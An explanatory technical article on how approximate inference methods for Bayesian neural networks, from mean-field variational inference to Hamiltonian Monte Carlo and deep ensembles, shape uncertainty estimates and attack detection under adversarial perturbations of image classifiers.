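# How approximate inference affects the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks under adversarial attack

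## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what can an adversarial input do to its uncertainty?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. The weights are the adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that turn an input such as an image into an output such as a probability for each possible label. Training a Bayesian neural network yields many plausible settings of the weights, each with its own predictions. The spread of those predictions for a new input indicates how much uncertainty the training data leave about the correct output.

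Researchers became interested in that spread as a defence against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network mislabels them. Ordinary networks tend to mislabel these images with high confidence. A Bayesian network might make the same mistakes but show high uncertainty, so that a person or program could set the images aside. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) measured higher uncertainty on attacked images of digits and concluded that Bayesian networks could be considered for detection. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) used stronger attacks and found that detection failed for every method they tried. Both groups approximated the distribution over weights because nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic network. The uncertainty on an attacked image therefore depends on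 the approximation as well as the strength of the attack.

### From prior to prediction

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, p(w), a distribution over the weights w that the modeller picks before looking at the data. A common choice is a separate Gaussian for each weight, centred on zero. The training data D, a set of inputs with their correct labels, enter through the likelihood p(D | w), which is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to those labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

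p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), with p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

Weight settings that fit the training labels, and that the prior does not make very improbable, receive high posterior density. To classify a new input x, one averages the predictions of all the settings and weights each by its posterior density. The result is the posterior predictive:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The integral p(D) is hard to compute because it runs over every weight at once. It has a closed formula for a model that is linear in its weights, with Gaussian noise, but not for a neural network, which is non-linear in its weights. Feng and colleagues could run their most exact sampling method only on a small network, which still has about 100,000 weights. Brute force is infeasible even at that size, because a grid with ten values per weight would need 10^100,000 evaluations, each a pass through the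 whole training set.

In practice one replaces the posterior with an approximate posterior q(w), which variational methods fit by optimisation and sampling methods build up from a long random walk through weight space. One then draws M weight settings w₁, …, w_M from q and averages their outputs:

p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p(y | x, w_m)

Feng and colleagues used 100 such samples for each prediction. Every uncertainty figure is computed from these samples, so it depends on q. If q is narrower than the true posterior, the samples vary less than they should, and the computed uncertainty is lower than the data justify.

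### Total uncertainty and its two parts

The usual summary of how unsure a prediction is, and the one meant here by total uncertainty, is the entropy of the posterior predictive:

H[p̄] = −Σ p̄(c) ln p̄(c), summed over the classes c

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln C, when all C classes are equally probable. This maximum is 0.693 nats for two classes and 2.303 nats for ten.

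High entropy can arise in two quite different ways. The image may be ambiguous, say a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, so that every weight sample divides its probability between the two. Or each sample may be sure of its answer while the answers conflict. The standard decomposition separates these cases:

H[p̄(y | x)] = (1/M) Σ H[p(y | x, w_m)] + I(y; w)

The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty of the individual samples, known as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is zero if all samples agree and grows as they diverge. It is used to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part that more training data could in principle remove.

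An example with two weight samples and two classes shows how this works. An output of (0.99, 0.01) has entropy −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056. The table gives four pairs of outputs, where the first class is correct.

| Output of sample 1 | Output of sample 2 | Total uncertainty | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
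| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

Mutual information can distinguish samples that confidently disagree from samples that are all unsure, which total uncertainty cannot do. But if both samples give the same wrong class a probability of 0.99, both measures have the same values as they would for two confident, correct samples, so a detector that relies on either measure accepts the image. Exact inference would not necessarily fix this. If nearly every weight setting that fits the training data makes the same mistake on an image, the true posterior's prediction is also confidently wrong.

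The last pair illustrates a known weakness of mutual information, which stays low when the samples favour different labels but each does so with low confidence. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, review this criticism and alternatives that compare the samples pair by pair. They also call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as either, depending on the class of model and the choice of features. Feng and colleagues found no advantage in using epistemic uncertainty alone and ran their main experiments on total uncertainty. Rawat and colleagues reported both, plus a cruder measure called the variation ratio, which is the share of weight samples that do not predict the most common label.

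### Adversarial examples and the attacker

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x, which has correct label y and pixel values between 0 and 1. In the formulation of *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), the attack succeeds if the most probable label for x + δ is no longer y, the size of δ is at most ε, and every pixel stays in the valid range. The experiments on Bayesian networks mostly measure size by the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel. A limit of ε = 0.1 therefore lets the attacker shift every pixel at once by up to a tenth of the full range. The limit is meant to keep the change hard to notice. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), it also lets researchers compare defences under the same conditions.

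According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a threat model specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, and a targeted one aims for a particular wrong label. The attacker's knowledge ranges from none to full access to the model and its defences, which is the white-box case. A white-box attacker of a Bayesian network knows the approximate posterior and can draw weight samples from it, but usually does not know the state of the random-number generator and so cannot tell which samples the defender will draw. Most tests assume a white-box attacker, though few real attackers would have this much access, because a defence that holds against one does not depend on secrecy.

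The two standard attacks both use gradients. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the simpler one from an argument about linear models. If a model computes w·x, the perturbation δ = ε sign(w) changes the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of pixels. For an image with 784 pixels, weights of magnitude 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the output changes by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. Random changes of the same size per pixel mostly cancel, and typically change the output by about 0.14. This is why networks that tolerate random noise can fail under a perturbation no larger than the noise.

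For a neural network with weights w and loss L, normally the cross-entropy −ln p(y | x, w), the same idea gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε sign(∇ₓ L(w, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives how the loss responds to each pixel. FGSM moves each pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassify 89.4% of the images, at an average confidence of 97.6%. Their explanation for why FGSM works assumes that the network is linear around each input, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicted this assumption by measuring more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

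Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in place of one large one:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α sign(∇ₓ L(w, x_t, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started each run from a random point within these limits. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. When they restarted the search 100,000 times on single images, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. That evidence comes from ordinary networks with one set of weights. A Bayesian network has a loss for each weight sample, and the attacker must target the average prediction.

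A network's robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that it still classifies correctly. Any measured value is an upper bound, since a better search may find perturbations that the last one missed. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on attacked images to make it more robust. That same network's accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40-step PGD, and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts.

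### How an attack on the label moves the uncertainty

Basic FGSM and PGD attacks raise the loss on the correct label without directly targeting uncertainty, but they still change it. With two classes, as the attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.5 and then to 0.01, the loss rises from 0.010 to 0.693 and then to 4.605. Total uncertainty rises from 0.056 to 0.693, then falls back to 0.056. High uncertainty can therefore serve as a warning if the attack stops just past the boundary between the classes, but not if it continues far enough for uncertainty to fall again.

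With ten classes, the effect on uncertainty is harder to predict, because the loss depends only on the probability assigned to the correct label. If that label keeps 0.01 and the other nine receive 0.11 each, the loss is again 4.605 but the total uncertainty is 2.23, close to the maximum. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a strong attack produces a confident error or high uncertainty, and the answer may differ between approximate posteriors. An attacker can also target uncertainty directly. Because uncertainty is a differentiable function of the input, the same gradient steps can lower it on a misclassified image, or raise it on a correctly classified one until a detector rejects the image.

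### How researchers score uncertainty

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −ln of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label, averaged over the test set. For a single input, NLL is 0.010 if the correct label gets a probability of 0.99, 0.693 if it gets 0.5 in an even split between two classes, and 4.605 if it gets only 0.01. NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. The Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, is also a proper scoring rule.

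Calibration error measures whether confidence matches accuracy. It is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the result is sensitive to the size of the bins and that a well-calibrated method can still be uninformative. For example, a network that gives every class 10% on a balanced ten-class test has zero calibration error, but its confidence is the same for every prediction and so can't show which ones to trust.

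When uncertainty is used to detect attacked images, the order of the scores matters more than their values. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Below 0.5, attacked images tend to receive lower uncertainty than clean ones.

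In selective prediction, the system outputs a label if the uncertainty is below a threshold and abstains otherwise. Lowering the threshold rejects more inputs, and accuracy on the rest rises if misclassified inputs tend to have higher uncertainty. Feng and colleagues calculate average selective accuracy (ASA) by measuring accuracy on the inputs kept at each rejection rate from 0% to 99%, in steps of one point, and averaging the results. They also average the NLL of the kept inputs over the same rates, which penalises confident errors. They treat ASA and AUROC as incomparable. One reason to do so is that an attacked image that the network still labels correctly, with low uncertainty, lowers AUROC but raises ASA.

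What counts as a good ASA depends on the test set. The usual one for attack detection is half clean and half attacked. Suppose the network gets all the clean images right and all the attacked ones wrong, and let r be the fraction rejected. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, so accuracy on the kept images is 0.5/(1 − r) until r reaches 0.5 and 1 from there on. The area under that curve is

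0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 = 84.7%

The worst detector rejects every clean image first. Accuracy is then (0.5 − r)/(1 − r) up to r = 0.5 and zero afterwards, with area

0.5 − 0.5 ln 2 = 15.3%

Rejecting at random keeps accuracy at 50% throughout. Feng and colleagues give the limits as 87.5% and 12.5%, because they treat the curve as a straight line up to the halfway point. It is not one: after a quarter of the images have gone, a perfect detector has 0.5/0.75 = 66.7% accuracy on the remainder, where a straight line would give 75%. Their own measurements agree with the curved version. On mixtures of familiar and foreign images, where the same arithmetic applies, their scores run from 15.15% to 84.17%. (Errors on the familiar images can push a score slightly under 15.3%.)

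The limits also change when an attack only partly succeeds. If the network still labels 40% of the attacked images correctly, then 70% of the whole test set is right, random rejection scores an ASA of 70%, and the possible range is about 34% to 95%. The same score would be good under an attack that fools the network every time, so one has to read ASA alongside robust accuracy.

### The image benchmarks

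Most of the evidence comes from three small image datasets, each with ten classes. The perturbation sizes in the table are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the images that Feng and colleagues used to test semantic shift detection, the task of rejecting kinds of input that were not in the network's training data.

| Benchmark | Images | Usual ε (maximum norm) | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
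| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 0.3 | FashionMNIST |
| FashionMNIST | Items of clothing, greyscale | 0.1 | MNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, colour | 8/255 (about 0.031) | SVHN, photographs of house numbers |

The limit for MNIST is almost ten times that for CIFAR-10 because nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, and people can still read a digit after a large change to each pixel. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which makes robust accuracy meaningless.

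Feng and colleagues chose these sizes because they are standard in the robustness literature and large enough to make ordinary models misclassify almost everything. At smaller sizes, they found that robust accuracy varied a good deal with the random seed and training settings, making it hard to attribute differences to the inference method. They also caution that many defences that work on MNIST fail on other data, so success on digits alone is fairly weak evidence that a detector works in general.

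## How do variational and sampling methods approximate the posterior, and what does each leave out?

Variational methods choose a family of simple distributions and search it for the member closest to the posterior. Sampling methods move through weight space so that, given enough time, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. MC dropout, SWAG and deep ensembles need less computation because they reuse ordinary training and treat the variation in its results as a substitute for the posterior. The approximations usually leave out correlations between weights, or entire modes, which are regions of high posterior density around one good setting of the weights. A neural network's posterior has many modes, and networks from different modes can disagree about inputs unlike their training data.

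### Mean-field variational inference

Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and treats the weights as independent. It looks for the means and standard deviations that minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior:

KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = ∫ q(w) ln [q(w) / p(w | D)] dw

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute it directly, because the posterior contains the intractable p(D), but Bayes' rule gives

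ln p(D) − KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

where E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. Since ln p(D) does not depend on q, raising the right-hand side must lower the divergence. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which can never exceed ln p(D), the log evidence. Its first term rewards weights that fit the training labels, and its second penalises q for departing from the prior.

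*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced the usual algorithm for maximising the ELBO, Bayes by Backprop. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for each weight.
2. Set the weight to w = μ + σε.
3. Run a batch of training images through the network with these weights and estimate the ELBO.
4. Move every μ and σ in the direction that raises the estimate.

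Because all the randomness is in ε, ordinary backpropagation can compute how the result changes with μ and σ. Implementations such as the one in *BBQ-Networks* (2016), a paper on dialogue systems, keep σ positive by setting σ = ln(1 + e^ρ) and adjusting ρ, which can be any real number.

With a Gaussian prior of mean zero and standard deviation s, the penalty for one weight is

ln(s/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s²) − ½

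If s = 1, a weight with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 adds 2.303 + 0.13 − 0.5 = 1.93 nats to the penalty. Training preserves this precision only if it improves the fit by at least as much. A weight with no effect on the fit returns to the prior, where the penalty is zero.

Gillis and Trappenberg note that the method doubles the number of parameters. Each prediction also takes many passes through the network. Even so, it is among the less computationally demanding Bayesian methods, and in 2015 its accuracy on MNIST was comparable to dropout's.

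### What independent weights cost: a worked example

Suppose a model has two weights and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Let the true posterior be Gaussian, with variance 1 for each weight and a correlation of 0.9. Both diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix are then 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26. For an approximation with independent variances s₁ and s₂, the part of the KL divergence that depends on them is

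½ (5.26 s₁ + 5.26 s₂ − ln s₁ − ln s₂)

This is smallest at s₁ = s₂ = 1/5.26 = 0.19, the variance of each weight when the other is known exactly.

| Input | True output variance | Mean-field output variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8 | 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.19 |
| (1, −1) | 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2 | 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38 |

In this example, the mean-field fit understates the variance tenfold for the input (1, 1) and overstates it almost twofold for (1, −1). It overstates the variance only for inputs within about 13 degrees of the line through (1, −1), or 14% of all directions, and understates it for the rest.

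Suppose a classifier's output is the log-odds of a class, ln[p/(1 − p)], and the two weights have means of 2 and 0. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) then both have mean log-odds of 2. At (1, 1), averaging over the true posterior gives the class a probability of about 0.78 and a total uncertainty of 0.53 nats, while the mean-field fit gives 0.87 and 0.39 nats. At (1, −1), the true posterior and the mean-field fit differ by less than 0.02 in both quantities, so the fit's overstated variance has hardly any effect there.

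The variances shrink because KL(q ‖ p) heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so q contracts to fit the posterior's narrowest direction. Minimising the reverse, KL(p ‖ q), would keep each weight's variance at 1 and give an output variance of 2 for both inputs, which is about half the true value for (1, 1) and ten times the true value for (1, −1). No divergence could give the correct variance for both inputs, because independent weights always give them the same output variance, s₁ + s₂.

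The mean-field approximation may do less damage in deep networks, which are not linear. *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) cites a theoretical result that mean-field posteriors of deep networks can match the flexibility of much richer posteriors of shallow ones. Great width causes a different problem. If the activation function (the non-linear step after each layer) is odd up to a constant, as the sigmoid is, the predictions of the best mean-field fit converge to those of the prior as the layer widens, so the training data lose their influence on the predictions. Sheinkman and Wade saw this with sigmoid networks of 1,000 and 2,000 hidden units, but not with ReLU, the activation function max(0, x).

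### Function-space variational inference

The ELBO's penalty compares distributions over weights, but users care about predictions, and the two can differ greatly. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that a vague prior over weights need not be vague over functions. They also found that changing the form of the weight prior had little effect on performance.

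FSVI replaces the penalty with a divergence between the distributions that q and the prior produce over the network's outputs. Nobody can compare outputs at every possible image, so one compares them at a finite set of context points. To get a formula, one treats the network as linear in its weights near their means:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; μ) + J(x)(w − μ)

If the weights are Gaussian with covariance S, the outputs at x are approximately Gaussian with covariance J(x) S J(x)ᵀ, where J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The divergence between two Gaussians has a closed form. The modeller can encourage high uncertainty on inputs unlike the training images by using such inputs as context points.

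This makes training require more computation, and the uncertainty depends on the modeller's choice of context points. The weights usually remain independent Gaussians around one mode. In the two-weight example, FSVI would therefore still have to give equal variances for (1, 1) and (1, −1), although the compromise value could differ from 0.38.

### MC dropout, Laplace and SWAG

Dropout switches off a random share p of a network's units at each training step. MC dropout also does this at test time and treats each random sub-network as one weight sample. It needs no extra parameters and works with any network that already has dropout. Its weakness is that the dropout rate largely fixes the spread of the weights. Dividing the surviving weights by 1 − p preserves their average and gives a weight of size m a variance of m² p/(1 − p), which is m² at p = 0.5 and m²/9 at p = 0.1. Doubling the training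 data would narrow the true posterior, but it doesn't change the factor p/(1 − p) unless someone also retunes the rate.

The Laplace approximation starts from the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the single weight setting with the highest posterior density. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights approximately finds such a setting. The method then computes the matrix A of second derivatives of −ln p(w | D) at that point and approximates the posterior with a Gaussian centred there with covariance A⁻¹. In the two-weight example, the full matrix recovers the posterior exactly, but keeping only its diagonal again gives variances of 0.19. For 100,000 weights, A has 10 billion entries, so practical versions factorise it or cover only the last layer. Gillis and Trappenberg note that one can add the approximation to a network after training.

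SWAG, or stochastic weight averaging Gaussian, also starts from a trained network. It continues gradient descent, records the weights along the way and fits a Gaussian to them. Much of the variation in the weights comes from mini-batches, the small random subsets of data used at each step, so the fitted spread depends on the learning rate as well as the posterior. Each of these three methods normally describes a single mode. MultiSWAG repeats SWAG from several starting points to cover more modes.

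### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

HMC assumes no shape for the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height, or potential energy, is U(w) = −ln[p(D | w) p(w)]. Good weight settings lie in the valleys. The unknown p(D) would only shift the whole landscape up or down, so HMC can ignore it. The particle also has a momentum r with as many components as there are weights, and in the simplest version its kinetic energy is ½‖r‖². The algorithm, which Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, set out in more general form, repeats these steps:

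1. Draw a fresh momentum from a Gaussian.
2. Simulate the particle's motion with many leapfrog steps of size Δ. Each one consists of a half-step for the momentum, r ← r − (Δ/2)∇U(w), a full step for the weights, w ← w + Δr, and another half-step for the momentum.
3. Compare the total energy E at the end with the energy at the start. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(E_start − E_end)), and otherwise record the old weights again.

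Frictionless motion conserves the energy E, so any change in E comes from the finite step size. Accepting or rejecting each proposed sample corrects for that error, and the distribution of the samples converges to the exact posterior as the running time goes to infinity.

A single weight with a standard Gaussian posterior, U(w) = w²/2, shows how the leapfrog step size Δ affects the acceptance probability. The weight starts at w = 0 with momentum r = 1, so the energy is 0.5. One step with Δ = 0.5 leads to w = 0.5 and r = 0.875, where the energy is 0.508 and the acceptance probability is 99%. With Δ = 1.5, the step leads to w = 1.5 and r = −0.125, where the energy is 1.133 and the acceptance probability is only 53%.

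For real networks, the step size has to be tiny. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and got an average acceptance probability of 72.2% with a step size of 0.00001, but 12.5% with 0.0005. The simulated path must still be long, or successive samples will be almost the same. They recommend a path length of π/2 times the prior's standard deviation, which would carry a particle a quarter of the way around its orbit if the posterior were a spherical Gaussian as wide as the prior. Their prior variance of 1/5 gives a path length of 0.702, which takes 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample at a step size of 0.00001.

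Each leapfrog step in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) needs a gradient over the entire training set, here 40,960 images. Three chains (independent runs) of 290 samples each therefore used about 61 million passes through the data, on as many as 512 specialised processors. Discarding the first 50 samples of each chain left 720. The paper presents HMC as a reference for judging other methods, not as a practical tool.

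Even with this much computation, nobody can prove that a chain has explored the whole posterior. A common check, R̂, compares the variance of samples pooled from all chains with the average variance within one chain. Values near 1 mean that the chains agree. On CIFAR-10, R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities but very large for some individual weights. The chains had settled in different parts of weight space but made similar predictions. A single chain also passed through weight settings with quite varied predictions, which suggests that paths of high density connect many modes.

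### Stochastic-gradient samplers

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) avoids full passes through the data. It estimates the gradient of U from a mini-batch, scaled up to the size of the training set, and adds noise at every step:

w ← w − (η/2) ∇Û(w) + √η ε

Here η is the step size, Û is the estimate of U, and ε is a fresh standard Gaussian draw for each weight. Without the noise, this would be ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic-gradient HMC (SGHMC) adds momentum. Some versions also raise and lower the step size in cycles so that the sampler can leave one region and explore another.

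The usual versions of stochastic-gradient MCMC are biased because they leave out the accept-or-reject step and because mini-batch noise distorts the distribution that the samples settle into. However, they need far less computation than HMC. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran SGLD for 10,000 passes through the data, about one six-thousandth as many as they used for HMC.

### Deep ensembles and the costs compared

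A deep ensemble trains several ordinary networks from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. Although the procedure doesn't explicitly use a posterior, each network is an approximate MAP solution. Different starting weights tend to lead to different modes, so the ensemble captures disagreement between modes that single-mode methods miss, but it leaves out the variation within each mode. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty among practical methods and attribute their strength to this variety of modes.

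| Method | Training cost | Modes covered | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | Twice the parameters of an ordinary network | One | Ignores correlations between weights |
| FSVI | More than mean-field, for the output penalty | Usually one | Depends on the context points |
| MC dropout | About one ordinary training run | Usually one | Spread depends on the dropout rate |
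| Laplace | One run plus a curvature calculation | One | Misses any non-Gaussian shape |
| SWAG | One run plus further training | One | Spread depends on the learning rate |
| HMC | About 61 million passes through the data on CIFAR-10 | Several, if they are connected or the chains start apart | Incomplete exploration |
| SGLD and SGHMC | Thousands of passes | One or several | Bias from mini-batches and the missing correction |
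| Deep ensemble | One run per member | Up to one per member | No spread within a mode |

### How close the approximations come to HMC

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues compared the predictions of HMC with those of methods that need less computation, using the same ResNet-20 for all of them. Agreement is the percentage of test images for which a method and HMC predict the same label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images, so a value of 0.1 means that a tenth of the probability is on different classes. The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C, which is the CIFAR-10 test set with noise, blur, pixelation and other damage added at five intensities. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

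| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement, clean | Total variation, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
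| Mean-field | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |

Mean-field inference is the furthest from HMC of all the methods that average several weight settings, though it is still much nearer than a single network. The deep ensemble, which many researchers do not count as Bayesian, is about as close as SGLD. (The paper's text puts the ensemble ahead of SGLD on total variation for clean images, but its own figures, 0.115 and 0.110, put it slightly behind.)

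On clean test images, mean-field inference, deep ensembles and single networks were all more confident than HMC, while SGLD was slightly less confident. HMC was underconfident on these images, and mean-field inference and deep ensembles were the best calibrated, so being closer to HMC did not mean better calibration. The choice of method might therefore depend on whether a researcher wants the true posterior or confidence that matches accuracy.

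Individual HMC samples gave confident predictions. On some images, the probability of the correct label varied between nearly 1 and nearly 0 along a chain. The average was uncertain because these confident predictions conflicted, and mutual information measures this kind of conflict. An approximation that covers only part of the posterior can miss it with little loss of accuracy.

HMC was modestly better than deep ensembles at detecting images from other datasets. Using the probability of the predicted label as the score, HMC separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble. For CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs with other labels, the AUROCs were 0.857 and 0.853. A detector designed for this task, based on the Mahalanobis distance, improved on the ensemble by more than HMC's better inference did, reaching 0.991 on SVHN and 0.882 on CIFAR-100.

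### Why accurate inference did worse on corrupted images

HMC had the lowest accuracy in the table on corrupted images, slightly below a single network. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues investigated why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). Covariate shift means the inputs change while the correct relation between input and label stays the same. They started with a ResNet-20 on heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, where HMC had 44% accuracy and the MAP solution had 69%, although HMC was more than five percentage points more accurate on clean images.

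The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, with a value of zero. In a fully connected network, the first-layer weights attached to these pixels are multiplied by zero for every training image, so they don't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior is the same as their prior, and HMC correctly samples them from it. When noise makes the corner pixels nonzero at test time, these random weights disturb the prediction. MAP training avoids this problem because its penalty on large weights pushes the unused ones to zero.

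The same happens whenever some weighted sum of pixels is constant across the training set. The data cannot determine the weights in that direction, so the exact posterior keeps the prior's full spread there. For convolutional networks, the condition applies to small patches instead of whole images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training data varied least. The noise hardly affected the MAP solution but reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

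Methods that need less computation avoid much of this because they stay close to MAP training. A deep ensemble averages approximate MAP solutions, SWAG builds its Gaussian from the path of the optimiser, and MC dropout modifies ordinary training. For mean-field inference, the two-weight model suggests one reason. Suppose two pixels always had the same value in training, so the data determined only the sum of their weights. With a prior variance of 1 per weight and 100 training inputs of (1, 1) with unit noise, the exact posterior gives an output variance of 2 for the new input (1, −1), while the mean-field fit gives 0.02. The mean-field predictions on such an input are steadier only because the fit has lost nearly all the uncertainty. A pixel that was always black is an exception, because the ELBO's penalty returns its weights to the prior, as exact inference does.

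Changing the prior helped more than making inference less accurate. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues gave the first layer a prior with low variance in directions where the training images hardly vary. With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles, although it still trailed the MAP solution on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. They also tried a cold posterior, which narrows the distribution by raising the posterior density to a power above 1. This improved accuracy under some kinds of noise but reduced it on MNIST images with altered brightness or added stripes, and the average gain was small.

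These results are about accuracy, but a method that loses accuracy can still alert the user by reporting higher uncertainty. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) observe in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that whether this happens depends on the method, because most procedures are calibrated only for test data that resemble the training data.

### Why later comparisons disagree

Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether HMC gives better uncertainty than mean-field inference. Klein found HMC clearly better at classification in a thesis on embedded hardware, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, while Sheinkman and Wade found mean-field inference better in most of their regression experiments. Both studies used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that sets the length of each path automatically.

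Klein's main comparison used Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits to MNIST, with FashionMNIST as the foreign data. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units. Accuracy was almost equal, at 95.8% for HMC and 96.6% for mean-field inference, but the AUROC for detecting foreign images was 0.99 for HMC and 0.75 for mean-field. Both methods gave the clothing images high average entropy per sample, which indicates ambiguity, but only HMC also gave them high mutual information, which indicates unfamiliarity. Mean-field inference therefore misclassified much of the uncertainty as ambiguity in the images.

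The choice of network mattered almost as much. Mean-field inference's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.93 when Klein applied it to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. There is no matching figure for HMC, which would have taken too long on LeNet-5. Someone with limited computing power may therefore have to choose between accurate inference in a poor network and rough inference in a better one.

The choice of activation function also affected the results. Klein tested ten on Two Half Moons, a two-dimensional toy problem. Accuracy stayed between 86% and 91%, while AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.87 for mean-field inference and from 0.48 to 0.97 for HMC. HMC had the higher AUROC with eight of the ten functions. With ReLU, mean-field inference scored 0.72 and HMC 0.86, but with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, mean-field inference scored higher, at 0.87 to HMC's 0.84. Klein considers mean-field inference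 more sensitive to the choice of activation function and more in need of tuning. The thesis's uncertainty maps support this view better than the AUROC scores do, since those vary about as widely for HMC.

Sheinkman and Wade fitted a one-dimensional curve, sin(10x)x², from 500 noisy points, and measured coverage, the share of test values that fall inside the model's 95% intervals. With one hidden layer, HMC predicted the curve more accurately at every width they tried. But its intervals for the underlying curve were too narrow, and mean-field inference with ReLU had better coverage. When they trained on the middle of the range and tested on the ends, HMC's coverage in wide networks fell almost to zero. As they added layers, mean-field inference with ReLU improved while HMC with ReLU became less accurate.

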